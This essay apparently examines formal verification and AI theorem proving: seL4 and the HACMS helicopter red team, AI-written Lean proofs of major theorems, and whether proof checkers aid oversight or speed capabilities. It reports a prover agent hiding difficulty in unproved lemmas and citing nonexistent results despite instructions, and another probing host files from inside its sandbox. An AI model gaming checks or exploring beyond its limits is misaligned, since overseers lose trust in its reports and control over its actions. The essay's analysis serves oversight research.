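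One of ARIA's suggested targets is the control software for private networks that use WireGuard, a common encryption tool. The specification would require that a device can learn about and reach only the machines its owner's access policy permits, even as keys change and people lose access. The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the service issuing identities is reliable. If that service gave an impostor a valid identity, the impostor would get in without contradicting the theorem.

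ARIA wants a red team because a specification can be incomplete and an assumption can fail in use. But a week is a short time for this, especially since the same team has to test three to five systems at once.

ARIA is now funding eight projects, more than it had planned. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The first sprint was to begin on 1 September 2026, which would put the first red-team reports in late October, but none appear to be public. A further round of applications closed on 31 October, and Innovate UK Business Connect said applicants would hear the outcome on 30 November.

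### What verified software has withstood

Until those reports appear, the best evidence comes from older software, especially the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4's designers proved that its code does what its specification requires in every case. This rules out whole families of errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The designers also proved that seL4 protects data from unauthorised reading and modification.

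Gerwin Klein and colleagues published the original proof in *seL4* in 2009. They assumed that the hardware, the C compiler and about 600 lines of hand-written assembly code all work correctly. Further proofs can remove some assumptions like these. The CompCert C compiler, for example, has a proof that the assembly code it produces is equivalent to the original program.

Such proofs have taken a great deal of work. ARIA estimates that verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly a line and a half per working day. At that rate, a million lines would take 2,900 person-years. CompCert took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

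DARPA tested whether formal verification made systems more secure in practice through its HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams put seL4 and other verified components into vehicles, including Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. In the summer of 2015, a red team was given access to one part of the helicopter's computer system and six weeks to reach the flight controls, but failed, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016).

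A harder test followed in February 2017, with a safety pilot on board. Klein and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) that rogue camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the mission computer during the flight. The attacks compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

The engineers had verified only the part of the system that keeps the other parts separate, so a compromised camera could not affect the rest of the helicopter. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to put a verified boundary around an AI that nobody can verify. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof in one respect, since a better attacker might have succeeded, but it also tests the proof's assumptions, which the proof itself cannot do. Today's attackers have AI that the HACMS red team lacked, so ARIA's new tests will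 be more informative than citing the helicopter result again.

### AI-written proofs about programs

The main change since HACMS is that AI can now write much of the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a language model had to write a program and whatever the checker needed to confirm that the program met the specification. Models with no special training for the task succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean.

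Part of the difference arises because Dafny and Verus hand many small steps to an automatic solver, while in Lean the author usually has to spell out more of the argument. The sets of tasks also differ, so the percentages can't be used to compare the three tools. The figures probably understate what AI can do now, because the models date from 2025. A more important limitation is that most of the tasks are short exercises and every model received a finished specification.

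In a project closer to real software, the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to produce a Lean version of zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer. It also obtained a proof that decompressing compressed data always returns exactly the original. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes the work but does not give its cost or the number of failed attempts, so it is hard to compare with seL4's 27 person-years.

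In symbols, the theorem is

decompress(compress(x)) = x for every x.

This property is useful because a compression library that corrupts files is worse than none. But two programs that copy their input unchanged also satisfy it, without compressing anything. The equation also does not cover files that the compressor would never produce, which an attacker is quite likely to send. To cover them, the specification would have to define a valid compressed file and state what the decompressor must do with an invalid one.

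### Why the specification becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a team needs one month to write a specification and eleven to prove that its program meets it. If AI makes the proving a hundred times faster, the whole job takes about 1.1 months, 90% of it spent on the specification. A further tenfold improvement in proving would save only about three days. Mistakes also shift toward the specification. As Ammann points out, even when proofs are reliable and plentiful, people still have to trust the specification and the assumptions around it.

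In *Intent Formalization* (2026), S. K. Lahiri describes an "intent gap" between what people want and what they have written down, and considers it the bottleneck for reliable software. AI can help close it. Lahiri reports that language models can write specifications at every level of formality, and that programmers make fewer mistakes on benchmark problems when an AI helps them make their intentions precise. Some systems already turn descriptions in ordinary prose into verified code.

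One can also test a specification before proving anything, by writing deliberately wrong programs and checking whether the specification excludes them. In the zlib example, a "compressor" that only copies its input would pass, revealing that the specification never mentions size. Lahiri says that automated measures of specification quality already match or exceed experts, but also lists automatic validation as an open problem, along with getting beyond benchmarks. The test is also limited because the tester has to think of the wrong program first.

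Lahiri also lists changes to existing software as an open problem. A shop that wants a student discount added to its software also expects refunds, taxes and all other prices to stay the same, but it doesn't write this down. A proof that students get the discount would not cover these expectations. An AI could ask the shop about each one, but after many questions the owner would stop reading carefully, so part of the research is deciding which questions are worth asking.

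Some specifications exist only in prose. ARIA notes that the description of a processor's instructions typically fills hundreds of pages of English, with ambiguities that come to light when two chips behave differently. Autoformalisation of the kind DARPA funds in mathematics would help translate these documents into formal specifications. Where the English is ambiguous, the translator would still have to choose between the possible meanings, and only the manufacturers can say which one they intended.

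### Proofs about neural networks

All of these proofs concern programs with readable instructions written by people or AI. A large neural network has no readable instructions, so a proof about it cannot build on anything like the insertion lemma in the sorting example.

The number of cases is one obstacle. In a common type of network, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. A network with only 300 such units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification tools avoid listing them by calculating a range for each unit that must contain its output. These ranges tend to widen from layer to layer and may become too wide to prove anything useful.

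For a network that controls a machine, one can often avoid explaining the network and prove something about the machine's behaviour instead. Ammann considers neural certificates a promising way to do this. A certificate is a mathematical function that gives every state of the system a score, V. Suppose V meets four conditions:

- V is never negative;
- V is at most 1 in every state where the system can start;
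- V is at least 100 in every unsafe state;
- from any safe state, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its present value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1% if scores are never negative, unsafe states score at least 100, and the average score starts no higher than 1 and cannot rise. If more than 1% of runs reached a score of 100, those runs alone would push the average above 1.

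An AI can train a second neural network to produce the scores, and a separate checker then confirms that the conditions hold. The check does not depend on how the network was trained, but it must cover every state, which becomes difficult as the number of variables increases. If the checker divides each variable's range into 100 intervals, a system with three variables has a million cells and a system with 30 has 10⁶⁰. Cleverer methods need fewer, but a national grid has far more than 30 variables. An active theory project listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, aims to extend such certificates to more complicated specifications. The 1% would also apply only to the world model, so it would not include modelling errors.

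A language model is much harder to verify, because it has no small set of physical states and nobody can write "gives honest advice" as a condition on V. Proofs about transformers, the type of network behind language models, exist only for very simple cases. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for tiny transformers whose only task was to pick the largest of a few numbers. Working out how the networks did this task allowed shorter proofs, but small unexplained errors in the networks' numbers added up and weakened the guarantee.

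Checking a network's answers one at a time is far easier. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2025), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to supply evidence for each answer. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the evidence is the multipliers −1 and 3, because 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must divide the left-hand side, so none can be larger than 6, and 6 itself divides both. This check is quick and would catch a wrong answer from a network of any size. But each new answer needs its own evidence, and most questions people ask a language model have no such evidence.

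## Does AI theorem proving strengthen oversight or speed up capabilities?

In mathematics, unlike most fields, an AI can completely justify its answer with a proof that a kernel checks. In 2026, AI agents wrote computer-checked proofs far too long for anyone to read. This is encouraging for safety proposals that require a few people to accept work they could not check by hand. But AI companies can use the same tools to build more capable models, and some of the new mathematics has weakened encryption.

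### What people still had to read

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof of 1995 runs to 129 pages. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents turned a simplified version of it into Lean in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, supervised them, and the mathematical help amounted to occasional remarks about which theorem to finish soon.

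Reading the proof at ten seconds a line would take one person about 18 years of full-time work. Nobody has to read it, because Lean checked it. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem matches the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A sceptic therefore has to read only one line about whole numbers, and trust the axioms, Lean's proof-checking kernel and the program that compared the statements.

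The agents could even have made mistakes in their definitions without invalidating the result. If they had defined "modular form", an object central to Wiles's argument, slightly wrongly and still completed the proof, their theorems about modular forms would be misleading. Fermat's Last Theorem would still be true, because its statement mentions only whole numbers. The other definitions matter when people want to reuse the intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who began a multi-year effort to formalise the same theorem in 2024, told Anthropic that such AI-written proofs are "now robust enough to be built upon".

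The classification of finite simple groups requires much more reading. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification lists them all. The human proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a 43.1-million-line Lean version in 24 days.

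The list consists of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups. Someone has to read the definitions of all of these to be sure that the Lean theorem states the classification. If the definition of one family were so broad that it included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial and the kernel would still accept it. Checking the definitions requires specialists, but it is far less work than reading 15,000 pages.

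The project also exposed errors in the human proof. Most were minor, but the team had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, about one for every 440 pages. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The theorem is true, but its published proof was wrong, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

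Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues used an AI agent to search for new proofs, and it settled 9 of 353 Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. The problem statements caused more trouble than the proofs. Erdős problem 125, for example, concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. Mathematicians define density in several ways, and the definitions can give different answers when the share keeps fluctuating as one counts higher. The agent first found a proof for a definition that was probably not the intended one. After mathematicians clarified the question, it settled the new version too.

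Experts on the team read the Lean statement after each Erdős success, but people can still disagree about how much the agent solved. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the nine statements come from seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four. In other cases it settled only a part or a variant. (Thomas Bloom runs the website that lists the problems.) This doesn't cast doubt on the proofs, but a kernel cannot determine whether a theorem answers the question Erdős asked.

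For the integer sequences, an AI also wrote the formal statements. The agent first had to prove that the formal definition of each sequence gave the right first few terms. If a sequence was supposed to be the square numbers, for instance, the agent might have to prove that the third term was 9. This check catches many bad definitions, but not mistakes in the conjecture about the sequence, so people also reviewed the 44 successes.

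### The case for oversight

Without a kernel, checking AI mathematics takes a lot of expert time. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which thirty expert referees reviewed 39 AI-written solutions to research problems. Each solution had two or three referees, so the project needed at least 78 reviews, and every new AI system would need more reviews. The referees also judged novelty and clarity, which a kernel can't do, though a kernel can check correctness for them.

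Buzzard expects the techniques behind the Fermat proof to root out errors in the existing literature, reduce referees' workload and allow rigorous checking of AI-written mathematics. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an early example. An AI had solved a problem that Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980, and mathematicians had published the argument in an ordinary paper. A second AI system then turned that paper into 8,513 lines of Lean. It received the target statements in a separate file, so people could read those statements themselves and rely on Lean's kernel to check the proof.

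It is also harder to get a wrong result past a kernel than past a set of tests. A program can pass a hundred tests by storing the answers, but a proof has to cover every case. When Chaudhuri and colleagues examined their agent's failures, they found that it often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma, which restated the target in slightly different words. Telling it not to do this didn't stop it. In other attempts it relied on "established results" that didn't exist. None of these attempts counted as a success, because Lean marks every step that lacks a proof. This is good evidence that theorem proving strengthens oversight, since Lean's check caught the unproved lemmas that the instruction had failed to prevent.

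The software around the kernel needs protection too, because an AI might tamper with it or exploit a flaw. The research institute Epoch AI therefore runs its provers and checker in separate containers with no network access. It also compared two independent checkers on the integer-sequence conjectures. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) reports that the best model scored 147 under one and 144 under the other, mainly because a few of the formal statements were defective. The difference is small, but a defective statement would matter if it were about the safety of a power station.

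Kernels also help outsiders find out what AI can do. Companies announce their successes but seldom say how many problems they tried. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed a list of 68 hard Erdős problems in advance and tested five models on it, with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Stronger models have come out since, but anyone can repeat the test on them. A model can't pass with a convincing but wrong proof, because the kernel would reject it.

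A philosophical objection is that people may accept a theorem before anyone understands it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) calls such results "verified but rootless". Anthropic agrees that a formal proof should not replace an explanation people can follow. How much this matters for oversight depends on what the overseers need. Someone who only wants to know whether a program leaks passwords can rely on the proof, but anyone who has to change the program will need to understand why it is secure.

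### The case that it speeds up capabilities

The features that make a kernel useful to overseers also make it useful for training. In reinforcement learning, a developer can give a model a formal statement and have it write, say, a thousand proofs. If the kernel accepts ten, training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in those ten. This requires no human graders, so developers can repeat it with millions of statements, and the model cannot earn the reward by sounding convincing.

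Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, built with reinforcement learning, reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two later systems each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a notoriously hard contest for North American undergraduates.

Better theorem proving would speed up AI in general if the skill carried over to other work, such as programming or planning experiments. Recent results show that skill carries over in the opposite direction, from general training to formal proof. Adamczewski gave general-purpose models a few simple tools and up to $50 for each of the 492 integer-sequence conjectures. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of them, while the far more elaborate system of Chaudhuri and colleagues had resolved 9% at a similar cost per success. (The comparison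 slightly favours Claude, which came out about three months after the model inside the other system.)

Measuring how training on formal proofs affects other skills would require training two copies of a model, only one of them on formal proofs, and comparing them on unrelated tasks. Neither Adamczewski nor Chaudhuri and colleagues did this, so their results don't show how much a company gains outside mathematics by training on Lean.

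Lean can also speed up research without further training of the model. Anthropic reports that writing Lean seems to help Claude prove new theorems. Claude uses partly finished formal proofs to test its ideas, much as it would use a numerical simulation. So a better proof assistant helps AI discover mathematics as well as helping people check it.

The funders know their work could speed up AI capabilities. ARIA has said that AI companies could use its toolkit to advance formal reasoning. DARPA hopes for better AI algorithms and faster factoring, and its preference for open-source tools means any AI company could use most of what expMath produces.

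#### Cryptography

AI has begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks, published on 28 July. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affects any system in use, and *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) stresses that HAWK was only a proposal.

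On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on a theoretical quantum attack on two post-quantum encryption standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Its unreleased models helped find the attack. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), the attack weakens the underlying mathematics only slightly, and the company sees no real-world risk.

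More serious news came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The weaknesses are unrelated to the November papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended. They have reported the weaknesses to the US government and are keeping their methods secret.

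Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether formal proof played any part. It may not have, because an attacker can usually check a result without a proof assistant's kernel. For example, anyone can check a claimed factorization of 8,633 by multiplying 89 by 97. These discoveries show that mathematically capable AI can be dangerous, but they are weak evidence that proof assistants make it more dangerous.

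Software can also be insecure despite a valid proof if its encryption is weak. If someone broke WireGuard's encryption, ARIA's proposed proof about private networks would still be valid, but the networks would not be secure.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cite this argument to defend testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release. Early discovery gives defenders time to act, but it helps less if they are slow to replace old encryption, since an adversary with a similar model could find the same weaknesses in the meantime.

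### Would it happen anyway?

Companies are improving theorem provers without public money, as Dalrymple expected when cancelling ARIA's machine-learning grant. A general-purpose model wrote the Fermat proof. Chaudhuri and colleagues, whose basic agent matched the full system's Erdős results, describe a shift from specially trained provers to simple programs built around general models. If companies are already building such models, expMath probably won't speed up capabilities much.

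By the same reasoning, public money spent on better provers will do little for oversight. Public funding can do more where companies have less to gain, for instance by paying people to audit formal statements or attack verified software. The part of expMath most useful for this is translation from Lean back into ordinary mathematical language, because it lets more people check what a theorem means.

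The shift to general models has also ended the hope Dalrymple and colleagues had in 2024 for a prover confined to formal mathematics and so unable to interfere with anything else. In tests on six Erdős statements described in *h1* (2026), a newer prover tried to use Lean to explore the files on the computer it was running on. The researchers had already cut it off from the internet and from existing solutions, and they then told it so to keep it from wasting its budget on looking.

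This was a minor incident, but it shows that developers now have to impose restrictions on a prover from outside. Developers can also lift those restrictions whenever they want. A company can use a general model to prove theorems in a sealed container, then use the same model to write AI training code.

### Where proofs do not reach

Much AI safety work produces no theorem that a proof assistant could check. For example, researchers have to forecast the risks of systems that don't exist yet, or work out whether a model is being deceptive. They also have to decide which projects are worth doing, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can help with this.

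A team had Claude write proposals for safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the team kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt strongly and mostly agreed. A model then had to pick the better proposal in each pair. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing.

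With 92 pairs, random guessing would score at least 60% about one time in 25, so the result is only modest evidence of any judgement. People scored 77% even though the team had already removed the most contentious cases, which shows that the task is hard for them too.

AI does much better at research with a measurable result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development, each with a score to improve, and measured how much computing they needed to match the best human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the expert. The estimate is rough, and the plausible range runs from slightly less than the expert's amount to under a quarter of it, but the models have improved quickly since late 2025.

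These two tests measure different things, so the gap between them can't be measured exactly. But it fits the view of Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). If they are right, AI will speed up research most where results are easy to score. This would favour capabilities over safety, because it is much easier for a developer to measure whether a model has become faster or better at programming than whether it would behave well in an untested situation.

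Some safety work is easy to score, though. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), frmsaul gives the example of making a model resist attempts to get it to break its rules. People can give such tasks even to an AI they don't trust, because they can check its results as they can check its proofs, and use the time saved on harder questions. frmsaul wants the safety community to build many more tests of this kind. Researchers would still have to decide what to measure and judge whether a technique that works on today's models will keep working on smarter ones.
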